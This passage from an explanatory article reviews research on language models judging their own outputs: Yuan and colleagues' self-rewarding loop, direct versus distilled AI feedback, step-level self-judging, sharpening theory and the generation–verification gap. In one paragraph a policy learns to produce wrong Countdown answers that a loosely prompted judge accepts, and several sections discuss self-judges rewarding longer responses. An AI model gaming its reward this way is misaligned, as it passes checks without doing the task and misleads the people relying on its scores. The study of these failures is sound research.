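Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the supervised baseline that wrote the pairs. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write get more weight, and no new labels are needed. With two rounds of retraining, the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate over the reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model used in place of human judges. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

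Much of that gain may have come from resetting the KL penalty. At each retraining, the researchers also changed the penalty to measure distance from the current policy, which let the policy move further from the baseline. In a single-run test, resetting the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without a fresher reward model. The researchers also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, which left them nearly equal. A pair 1,000 times more likely under the current policy would count less than 1% more. Staleness looks like a real problem, but in this experiment it seems to have lowered the win rate by only a few points.

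In Lee and colleagues' summarization run, older models had written many of the summaries used to train the reward model, so its training data didn't match the policy's summaries from the start. A reward model trained on the policy's own early summaries might have done better.

Direct scoring only partly avoids the problem. The labeler isn't tied to a narrow set of training summaries, but it is also frozen, and the policy can still drift toward responses the labeler misjudges.

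### What else differed between the runs

The labeler compared pairs in the distilled run and scored single summaries in the direct run. Comparing is generally easier. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language-model judges on descriptions of a simulated landing, and both were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them one at a time. The stronger judge gave so many 0s and 9s that half the score-based pairs within a training checkpoint were ties. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, makes exact ties much rarer.

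The XS model, though, had a strong position bias when comparing summaries. Direct scoring may have won mainly because it rates one summary at a time, which avoids this bias. That explanation is at least as plausible as staleness. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the direct scores agree with human preferences, which would help separate the two explanations. Training a reward model on the labeler's scores for single summaries would also help.

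Unlike the scoring prompt, the pairwise prompt also asked for a written rationale. Reasoning tends to push a judge's probabilities toward 0 or 1, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) presents evidence that this can make its judgments worse.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared policies trained on a judge's bare verdicts with policies trained on verdicts that followed a critique. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, and the policies had 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, leaving out the critique had no clear advantage. It gave a better policy in four of eight comparisons, a worse policy in three, and a tie in one.

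Asking the same judge for a verdict and then a critique was best or joint best in all eight. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so the advantage over a bare verdict must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Small changes to a prompt may therefore matter about as much as the design choices researchers set out to test.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a clearer pattern in creative writing. They trained some judges to answer immediately and others to reason first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods. The final grader was a model that answers immediately, so it may have favored judges like itself.

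A direct score always lies between −1 and 1, while a reward model's scores have no fixed range. The same KL coefficient can therefore restrain a policy trained with one method more than a policy trained with the other.

### What each route costs

In the same-size experiment, direct feedback probably took less compute. The distilled route required the developer to label up to 92,000 pairs and then train a reward model on those labels. The labeler produced a rationale and a verdict for each order of the two responses, which made four calls per pair, or up to about 368,000 in total.

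Reinforcement learning went through roughly 117,000 posts eight times. At one summary per post each time, there were about 935,000 summaries to score with either method. The reward model was also an XS model, so scoring a summary took one pass through a network of the same size in both cases. Direct scoring only added a slightly longer prompt.

A large labeler reverses this. In the distilled route, it labels the pairs once, and a small reward model scores the 935,000 summaries during training. In the direct route, the large labeler has to score every summary itself. The compute for a pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a labeler ten times larger needs about ten times as much compute for scoring. Lee and colleagues point out that an even larger labeler need not be too expensive in the distilled route, because it labels the pairs only once. Written reasoning further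 increases the compute needed for direct feedback, because the judge has to generate a rationale for every new response.

Strict self-improvement can save memory too. The KL penalty already requires a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, and that copy can also score the responses.

### Rewards from the model's own verdicts

Later work has mostly applied direct feedback to problems with checkable answers, where researchers can measure the judge's errors. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning from self reward (RLSR). A frozen Qwen 2.5 7B model judged answers from a policy that started as the same model. The judge received only the question and the final answer, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

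The researchers trained the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with $7\times3-2$. With the three less explicit of four judging prompts, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its true performance suffered. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20% over the baseline, much like a policy trained with a program that checks the arithmetic. The researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to reduce false acceptances, so some human knowledge about good judging still went into the reward.

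They also trained on simple integration problems, where the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of correct ones. Correct answers therefore earned about 0.9 on average and incorrect ones about 0.1. That gap is a strong signal, and accuracy kept rising despite the errors.

In the most ambitious test, the model practiced on about 9,000 integration problems, generated with a method in which the model writes its own variants. It then scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, an 8% improvement over the base model. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point lead means little. Progress eventually stopped, which the researchers attribute to the frozen judge. They didn't train a reward model for comparison.

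They also don't report a run with random rewards, which would be a useful control because some Qwen models have improved at mathematics even when the reward was random. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) included this control in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using a 27-billion-parameter judge and read the reward from its token probabilities, much as Lee and colleagues had. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 75.5%, compared with 72.8% for random rewards and 76.9% for training on the correct answers. This shows that the probabilities themselves can provide a useful reward, but it isn't evidence for self-improvement because the judge was far larger than the policy.

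### Direct scoring against a trained reward model

Among later studies, *URPO* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) comes closest to repeating the comparison. It compares three sources of reward for open-ended prompts when training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The first was an ordinary reward model that gives a single number. The second was a generative reward model, which reads several responses together and writes a score for each. The third was the policy itself, which scored its own eight responses in the same way. GPT-4o graded the results on AlpacaEval 2.

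| Source of the reward | Starting from the base model | Starting after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 41.61 | 14.53 |
| Ordinary reward model | 36.40 | 28.32 |
| Generative reward model | 42.24 | 39.38 |
| The policy itself | 44.84 | 42.36 |

Self-scoring did best in both columns, beating the ordinary reward model by 8.4 points from the base model and 14.0 after SFT. But the separate generative reward model achieved most of that gain, beating the ordinary one by 5.8 and 11.1 points. Reading the responses side by side and writing out scores therefore seems to have helped more than having the policy do the judging.

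The self-judge kept training on preference data and on reasoning problems with known answers, so it wasn't an off-the-shelf labeler either. Without the preference data, the model scored 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of judging accuracy, compared with 85.2 when trained on both. This supports training the judge rather than relying on a prompt alone.

Raychev and colleagues also found that training the judge helped. They used a 4-billion-parameter judge to compare fresh pairs of stories from a policy of the same size, and trained the policy on each verdict with DPO. When the judges answered immediately, the policy's Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses as in chess, peaked at 476 with an off-the-shelf judge and at 961 with one trained on a 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts. The same 32-billion-parameter model also graded the stories, which gave the trained judge an advantage.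 In this setting, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line, so the higher rating is weak evidence of better writing.

A prompted judge can also give nearly every response the same score. If every response in a group gets an 8, none is above the group's average, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this argument for a trained reward model, which can learn to distinguish similar attempts at the same problem.

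A same-size labeler may work better when it is asked more specific questions. *ACE-RL* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing tasks. The model scored 78.2 on a writing benchmark when trained with an ordinary judge of the same size, and 79.7 with an 8-billion-parameter judge. It scored 81.8 when it instead checked its own responses against specific constraints during training.

Some large developers now use the policy as its own judge. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced ordinary reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses against a written rubric. Kimi K2's developers used a similar self-critique reward based on pairwise comparisons.

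## How does a self-rewarding loop work, and what did its first rounds gain?

Ordinary preference training uses a frozen reward model, which can only be as good as the human comparisons it was trained on. Yuan and colleagues designed their self-rewarding loop to replace that model, hoping that the judge would improve along with the policy.

In their experiment, two rounds roughly doubled the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 9.94% to 20.44%. Part of that gain probably came from longer responses, and most of the judge's improvement came before the loop began. The results are also from 2024 and used Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and which is far behind current models. Later work tests whether the gains last.

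### Before the first round

The loop needs a model that can already follow instructions and score responses in a fixed format. Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B, which they call $M_0$. They took two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people wrote and ranked responses to one another's prompts. The first set has 3,200 English prompts, each with a response that people ranked highest. Fine-tuning $M_0$ on this set alone gives the supervised baseline.

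The second set taught the model to judge. Open Assistant often has several human responses to one prompt, ranked by humans, but no scores out of five or written justifications, so the researchers had the supervised baseline produce these using the additive rubric described earlier. They kept an evaluation only when its scores agreed with the human ranking. Because the baseline gave so many responses a 4, the researchers also discarded some of the 4s. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.

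The model wrote its own training examples for judging, which were then filtered using human rankings. Fine-tuning $M_0$ on both sets gives $M_1$, the model that enters the loop. Learning to judge did not make its responses worse. In GPT-4's comparison with the baseline, $M_1$ won on 30.5% of prompts, lost on 30.9%, and tied on the rest.

### One round, step by step

The first round turns $M_1$ into $M_2$:

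1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts. It sees eight examples each time, mostly from Open Assistant, and a filter removes prompts that are too similar to earlier ones.
2. $M_1$ writes four responses to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. $M_1$ scores each response three times on the five-point rubric, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages become the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair. If the two averages are equal, the researchers drop the prompt.
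5. DPO trains $M_1$ on these pairs, with $\beta=0.1$. The result is $M_2$.

In the next round, $M_2$ writes and scores responses to a fresh set of prompts, and DPO turns it into $M_3$.

One prompt in the paper is a request for tips on taking better photos with a smartphone. The scores in this table are invented to show how the model's ratings become a preference pair.

| Response | Three scores | Average |
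|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| D | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |

A becomes the chosen response and D the rejected one, and B and C are not used. Training then makes A more likely relative to D. Repeated scoring matters here because A, B and C tied on their first score.

Yuan and colleagues print the real pair of responses for this prompt. Which one is better is less clear than the invented scores make it look, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. Both give the same eight tips in almost the same order. The chosen response names three editing apps and ends with a short summary, while the rejected one suggests using a lamp for extra light.

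Taking the best and worst of four responses picks out real differences in quality, but it also picks out random error. Suppose all four responses are equally good, and each score the judge gives is a 4 with probability 0.8, or a 3 or a 5 with probability 0.1 each. If the judge scores each response three times, the four averages will all be equal only about 10% of the time. The other 90% of such prompts would yield a pair with no information about quality. These errors act like the random label noise discussed earlier, unless a systematic factor, such as length, determines which response scores highest.

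The first round used about 5,000 prompts and produced 3,964 pairs. The second used about 15,000 and produced 6,942, so the share of prompts that yielded a pair seems to have fallen from about 79% to 46%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps $M_2$ gave its own responses equal scores more often.

The loop also relied in a small way on an outside model, Claude 2, which was stronger than $M_1$. Every 200 steps, the researchers saved a checkpoint and had Claude 2 compare that checkpoint's responses to 253 validation prompts with the previous checkpoint's. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop training. Claude 2 did not influence which responses went into the pairs.

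### Results by round

Yuan and colleagues call $M_1$ "Iteration 1", although it was trained by supervised fine-tuning, without self-generated preference pairs. Their three iterations therefore include two rounds of training on such pairs.

| Measure | Supervised baseline | $M_1$ (before the loop) | $M_2$ (one round) | $M_3$ (two rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | not reported | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
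| Wins and losses against the baseline | – | 30.5% / 30.9% | 49.2% / 14.5% | 62.5% / 9.8% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judge's pairwise agreement with people | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean response length in characters | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

For the comparisons with the baseline, GPT-4 judged pairs of responses to 256 prompts in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever its two verdicts disagreed. $M_2$ also beat $M_1$, winning 55.5% of comparisons and losing 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$, winning 47.7% and losing 12.5%. The published version of the paper adds a third round, which raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 22.97%, a smaller gain than in either earlier round. The paper gives no other results for that model.

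The most informative comparison is with Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same pretrained model using more than a million human annotations. It scored 13.87% on AlpacaEval 2, lower than $M_2$, even though the self-rewarding model started with only a few thousand human examples. This result is impressive if the benchmark measures quality fairly.

There is some reason to doubt that $M_3$ improved as much as its score implies. It scored higher than Claude 2, at 17.19%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, at 15.76%. It would be surprising if two rounds of self-judging had really made a Llama 2 model a better assistant than GPT-4. The improvement on MT-Bench is much smaller, at about half a point out of ten.

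### Did the judge improve?

The argument for the loop depends on the judge getting better. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose by 13.6 percentage points when the model learned from the judging examples, then by only 3.0 points in total over the next two rounds, with a gain in each. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from data that human rankings had filtered.

The later gain of 3.0 points could also be partly chance. The test set has 541 examples, with an average of 2.85 ranked responses per prompt. If each example is one response, there are about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 1.8 points. The difference between models is somewhat more reliable than that, because all of them were tested on the same pairs. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ranking also rose, from 0.279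 to 0.349. The share of perfect scores that went to the response people ranked highest rose from 41.5% for $M_1$ to 44.3% for $M_2$, then fell to 43.2% for $M_3$.

Yuan and colleagues added no new judging examples after $M_1$, so any later improvement in judging must have been a side effect of training on responses. They suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows the judging instructions better. This is plausible for a model as weak at following instructions as $M_1$, and the effect of changing the judging prompt supports it. When they gave the supervised baseline a different five-point prompt, which described each score as a separate category, its agreement with people fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. A model this sensitive to wording has room to improve just by understanding the task better.

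The test set also leaves out the judgments that matter most for the loop, in which the judge chooses among four responses that the same model wrote to the same prompt. Those responses can be as alike as the two lists of photo tips, whereas the test set's responses were written by people and can differ a lot in quality and style. The judge's accuracy on pairs from the loop could be much lower than 80%, and the paper doesn't measure it.

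The paper also doesn't report a run with a frozen judge, in which $M_1$ would score the responses in both rounds. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the second round's gain came from the updated judge and how much came from training on more pairs, written by a better policy.

### How much of the gain was length?

The average response grew 42% longer in the first round and a further 64% in the second, making it 2.3 times as long as before the loop. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may have contributed to the results.

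The rubric gives its fourth point for a comprehensive answer and its fifth for one with nothing superfluous. A judge that is better at detecting what a response includes than what it could omit will tend to score longer responses higher.

The win rates in the table are not corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues showed that just asking a model for more detail can raise its win rate on this benchmark by much more than the ten points gained here, so longer answers may explain some or all of the gain.

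A later experiment suggests that the loop produces a real gain beyond longer answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applies the ordinary self-rewarding loop to Llama 3 8B Instruct, with an added rule that picks the shorter response when two scores are close. The length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 35.5%. GPT-4 still did the grading, but a bias toward long answers can't explain this increase in the same way.

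Yuan and colleagues also checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones. They picked 50 of the 256 prompts at random, and three raters voted on each pair of responses without knowing which model had written which. The later models had larger leads over the baseline, as they did when GPT-4 was the judge. The raters were the paper's own authors, though, and 50 prompts is a very small sample. If a model wins 60% of 50 comparisons, the standard error is about seven points, which is small enough to confirm a large lead over the baseline but not a difference between two successive rounds. People also tend to prefer fuller answers, so using human raters doesn't remove the problem of length.

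### Mathematics barely gained

The loop did not improve results on problems with known answers, where scoring doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell from 60.27% for $M_1$ to 59.29% and then 57.70%. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, it fell from 35.48% to 31.86%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at about 69%.

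Yuan and colleagues call these results roughly similar to the baselines, and note that preference training often slightly lowers a model's scores on such tests. They add that some of the benchmarks measure which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability, which is quite different from what the loop trains. This is true of several of the multiple-choice tests, but on GSM8K and Natural Questions the model has to produce the answer itself.

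The graded benchmarks show similar results. On MT-Bench, the combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, and the score for reasoning alone ended at 4.80, below the supervised baseline's 5.30. When the researchers sorted AlpacaEval's prompts by subject, win rates rose in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning, a category with only 52 of the 805 prompts and therefore little effect on the overall win rate.

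One explanation is that the Open Assistant prompts contain few reasoning problems, so the model got little training on them. Another is that the model is a poor judge of mathematics, because spotting an error takes much the same skill as avoiding it. Yuan and colleagues favor the first explanation, but they also conclude that their training mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has.

The judging examples may have improved the model's mathematics more than the loop did. Adding them to supervised fine-tuning coincided with a rise in GSM8K accuracy from 50.72% to 60.27%. Writing justifications before scoring may have taught the model to reason in writing, though the paper doesn't test this.

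### Removing parts of the loop

The researchers also tried the loop without the judging examples. They started from the supervised baseline and had it judge its own responses using only the prompt. It often failed to give a score in the right format, and when it succeeded, the score was usually 4. As a result, the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs. The model still improved on the baseline but did much worse than the main version. Because it trained on so much less data, we can't tell whether its pairs were also worse.

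In another test, the researchers used only the good responses. They combined the human-written examples with 11,254 responses that the model had scored 5 out of 5, then repeated supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the supervised baseline and lost 30%, so the extra data had no measurable benefit. None of the other settings they tried worked either.

One possible reason is that a perfect score was a weak sign that a response was the best available. When $M_1$ gave a response 5 out of 5, people had ranked that response highest only 41.5% of the time. With an average of 2.85 responses per prompt, picking at random would be right about 35% of the time. The same model put two responses in the right order on nearly 79% of pairs. Preference pairs use that relative judgment, while fine-tuning on high scorers discards it. Fine-tuning on responses the model already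 produces often also changes it little, whereas a rejected response gives it a new example to move away from.

The main experiment took all its prompts from Llama 2-Chat, mostly for convenience. In a smaller test of 30 trials, $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ could all write usable new prompts, although $M_2$ and $M_3$ tended to go on and answer them. The loop could probably have supplied its own prompts with some extra filtering.

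### Judging one step at a time

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, adapted the loop to mathematics by having the model judge single steps of a solution. They argue that a score for a whole solution is too coarse, because a long solution can contain both good and bad steps, and that it is hard to say what makes a solution worth a 3 and not a 4. In their test, GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when comparing two possible next steps, but only 32% of the time when scoring whole solutions. The size of that gap is somewhat misleading, because agreeing on a score is harder when there are more possible scores than outcomes of a comparison.

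Their starting models were the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already specialized for mathematics. The researchers relied heavily on outside data and models to prepare them for the loop. To train them to solve problems, the researchers took 28,889 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public dataset, and had OpenAI's o1 divide them into numbered steps. To train them to judge, they first trained a separate 72-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on individual steps. This model picked the best and worst candidates from a search over possible next steps. Then o1 compared each pair in both orders and explained its choice, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which o1 was consistent and agreed with the first model. This left 4,179 judging examples for training and 500 for testing.

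In the loop itself, the model builds each solution one step at a time. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. A candidate's score is the number of others it beats:

$$\text{Score}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}O(s_i,s_j)$$

Here $O(s_i,s_j)$ is 1 if the judge picks step $s_i$ over step $s_j$, and 0 otherwise. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen step and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected step. The model then continues from the chosen step and repeats the process until the solution is complete. If all six candidates have the same score, the model goes back a step. DPO trains on the pairs as usual, except that the prompt includes the problem and all the steps so far.

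One solution yields many pairs, so the loop needs few problems. The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. For comparison, the researchers ran the ordinary loop on the same models, using Yuan and colleagues' rubric to score whole solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and what it judges | Before the loop | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
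|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Judging single steps looks clearly better on average, with a gain of 4.4 points for the small model and 4.7 for the large one, but about four-fifths of the large model's gain comes from just eight problems. The average weights every benchmark equally, even though the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, has only 30 problems and the 2023 AMC set has only 40. After the loop, the large model solved three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems.

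On the four larger benchmarks, judging single steps raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points for the small model and 1.3 for the large one, compared with 0.9 and 0.2 for the ordinary loop. Judging single steps still does better, but by a smaller margin. The large model's apparent decline under the ordinary loop also results from only a few problems, since it solved one fewer on the AIME and two fewer on the AMC.

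Here too, most of the improvement came before the loop. Supervised fine-tuning on the prepared data raised the small model's average from 36.1 to 51.3 and the large model's from 48.6 to 55.9.

The judge didn't improve during the rounds. With three examples in its prompt, the untrained small model chose the better step on 57.2% of test pairs. After fine-tuning it was right on 92.8%, and after three rounds on 92.2%. The large model scored 95.6% both before and after the loop. Zhang and colleagues see a slight decline and recovery in between, but the changes amount to at most six of the 500 test pairs. The test overstates the judge's accuracy because it contains only pairs on which o1 and the other model agreed.

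So the policy got better at mathematics while its judge stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues had hoped for a different process, in which judging and responses improve each other. A good judge, trained beforehand with help from human labels and a stronger model, was enough for three rounds of modest gains.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the large model's solutions also went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became 58% longer, so total length hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of better steps, but say the judge's preferences also play a part. A judge that compares single steps will probably favor one that gets more done, and a model can win the comparison by combining two steps into one. That would be a form of length bias, though milder than in the original loop, where whole responses more than doubled in length.

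The trained judge is also useful after training. When the large model wrote six candidates for each step and kept the one it judged best, its average rose from 60.6 to 62.4. The same procedure raised the pre-loop model's average from 55.9 to 58.2, so choosing among candidates when answering helped it less than three rounds of training, which raised its average to 60.6.

Other researchers still judge individual steps but don't use a model's opinion for the labels. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a judge that learns from what happens after each part of a solution. The researchers have a model finish the solution many times from that point and compare how often it succeeds. This requires problems with known answers, but it trains the judge on whether a step helps.

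## Where can improvement come from when the model is its own judge?

In a self-rewarding loop, nobody tells the model which of its responses are right, yet its measured output can improve. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this look impossible. Let $A$ be the correct answers to some questions, $M$ a model trained on data about them, and $D$ the responses and scores that the model then produces. If $D$ depends on $A$ only through $M$, then

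$$I(A;D)\le I(A;M)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Data a model produces can't contain more information about the correct answers than the model already had.

The inequality limits how much information there is, but not how easy it is to use. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so finding them adds no information, but it would take most people a while. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that more computation can make information easier to access without violating the inequality. Checking the factors is also much quicker than finding them.

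### Recognizing a response that is hard to produce

The main explanation for self-improvement is that a model may identify good responses more reliably than it produces them. Training the model on the responses it rates higher then makes its better responses more frequent.

Take the Countdown puzzle from earlier, making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, and suppose that a model solves it with probability $p=0.1$ on each attempt. The chance of at least one correct solution among $N$ independent attempts is

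$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $N=8$, this is $1-0.9^8\approx0.57$. If the judge always picks a correct solution when there is one, the chosen response is right 57% of the time. A model that learned to reproduce those choices perfectly would be right equally often on its first attempt. The improvement comes from the extra work of trying eight times and checking, and training saves the model from repeating that work for every user.

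If the judge can't tell which solutions are correct, its choice is no better than random, and the chosen response is right only 10% of the time. More attempts don't change this, even though a set of 50 will almost certainly include a correct solution.

Most judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and that the model trains on everything accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

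$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}\approx0.31$$

So even a fairly unreliable judge can triple the success rate. But the model has to produce the right answer sometimes. If $p=0.001$, eight attempts include a correct one less than 1% of the time, so a perfect judge would rarely have a correct answer to choose.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, turned this idea into a theory. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, meaning a score that comes from the model alone. A prompted verdict would count, but their theorems use something simpler, the log-probability that the starting model gives to the response:

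$$r_{\text{self}}(y|x)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)$$

A model can need training to give its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time, and the most likely first token doesn't always begin the most likely response. Suppose a model begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. "A" has only two continuations, equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 0.3. One continuation of "B" has a probability of 0.9, so that full response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with "A" and misses the most probable response. Finding that response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known, but computing the probability of a given response is easy.

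Let $y^*(x)$ be the starting model's most probable response to prompt $x$, and $\mu$ the distribution of prompts. Huang and colleagues call a trained model $\hat\pi$ $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)|x)\ge1-\delta\big]\ge1-\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, for example, the trained model must give the starting model's top response at least 90% of the time, on at least 95% of prompts.

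Their main guarantee is for a simple procedure: sample $N$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, keep the most probable one, and fine-tune on the results. How well it works depends on the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)|x)}\right]$$

This is the average number of samples it takes to see the top response once. If that response always has a probability of 0.1, the coefficient is 10. When $N=N^*\log(2/\delta)$ for a chosen number $N^*$, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\rho$:

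$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x)|x)\le1-\delta\big]\lesssim\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^*}$$

The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. The first term is the error from learning on a limited number of prompts. The second comes from prompts whose top response never appeared among the samples. The theorem also assumes that one of the possible models can reproduce the chosen responses exactly.

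Huang and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can do better under further assumptions.

The researchers separately tested whether the most probable response is a good one. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from several models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept the most probable. This beat ordinary sampling in every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding in only some combinations, including at least one task for every model. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases, more samples made the results worse, either because a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to quality or because the method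 chose short responses that skipped the reasoning.

They then fine-tuned on the chosen responses for four promising combinations. At the best checkpoint, accuracy was 2% to 19% higher than with greedy decoding, so training can retain some of the benefit of repeated sampling. They did not test a prompted judge, although such judges fit their definition.

### Measuring the gap between generating and verifying

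Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, did use prompted judges. They measured how much a model's accuracy rises when its own verdicts filter its responses, before any training takes place. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, the generation–verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

Here $J$ is average accuracy, $\hat u_g$ is the verifier's score for a response, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for responses above a threshold and 0 for the rest. In the puzzle example, the unreliable judge raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.31, a gap of 0.21. Self-improvement is the case where $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

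Measuring the gap before training separates the value of the judging from the side effects of fine-tuning. In one of Song and colleagues' training runs, two models improved more in the first round than their gaps could explain. The extra improvement came from learning the required answer format, which made more answers count as correct.

The researchers also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room left for improvement. For the puzzle, the relative gap is $0.21/0.9\approx0.23$. The relative measure makes it easier to compare weak models with strong ones, whose few remaining errors tend to be subtle.

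The researchers tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 responses per question and judged each response once. The judging methods included the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", a written rationale followed by a verdict or score, and a knockout tournament between responses. The table gives results in percent for Qwen-2 on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, using a rationale and a yes-or-no verdict.

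| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.19 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | 48.82 | 1.26 | 4.45 |
| 7B | 76.42 | 2.36 | 16.46 |
| 72B | 81.69 | 2.51 | 20.16 |

These gaps are real but small, and filtering added at most 2.5 points, much less than in the puzzle example. The relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, at least for some kinds of judging. When Song and colleagues used different models to generate and verify, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

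They conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves, which is a bit too strong for their data. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained 4.59 points when it kept the 30% of its responses that it rated most likely to be correct. How a developer asks the model to judge its responses can also affect whether a gap appears.

On some tasks there was almost no gap at any size. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.45% of the trivia in Natural Questions correctly, but filtering its answers by its own judgments changed that by less than half a percentage point. Recognizing the right name or date takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so checking adds little. The original self-rewarding loop did not improve on that dataset either.

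Sudoku should be the opposite case, because a finished grid is easy to check. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.82% to about 26%, but it didn't help the 7-billion-parameter version, which couldn't carry out the check. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' pretraining data included plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku.

Qwen-1.5 models were trained repeatedly on their own filtered responses to GSM8K. Within two or three rounds, the accuracy gained by choosing among a model's responses with its own verdicts fell nearly to zero. The gain shrank about as fast for larger models as for smaller ones.

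### A guarantee for repeated rounds

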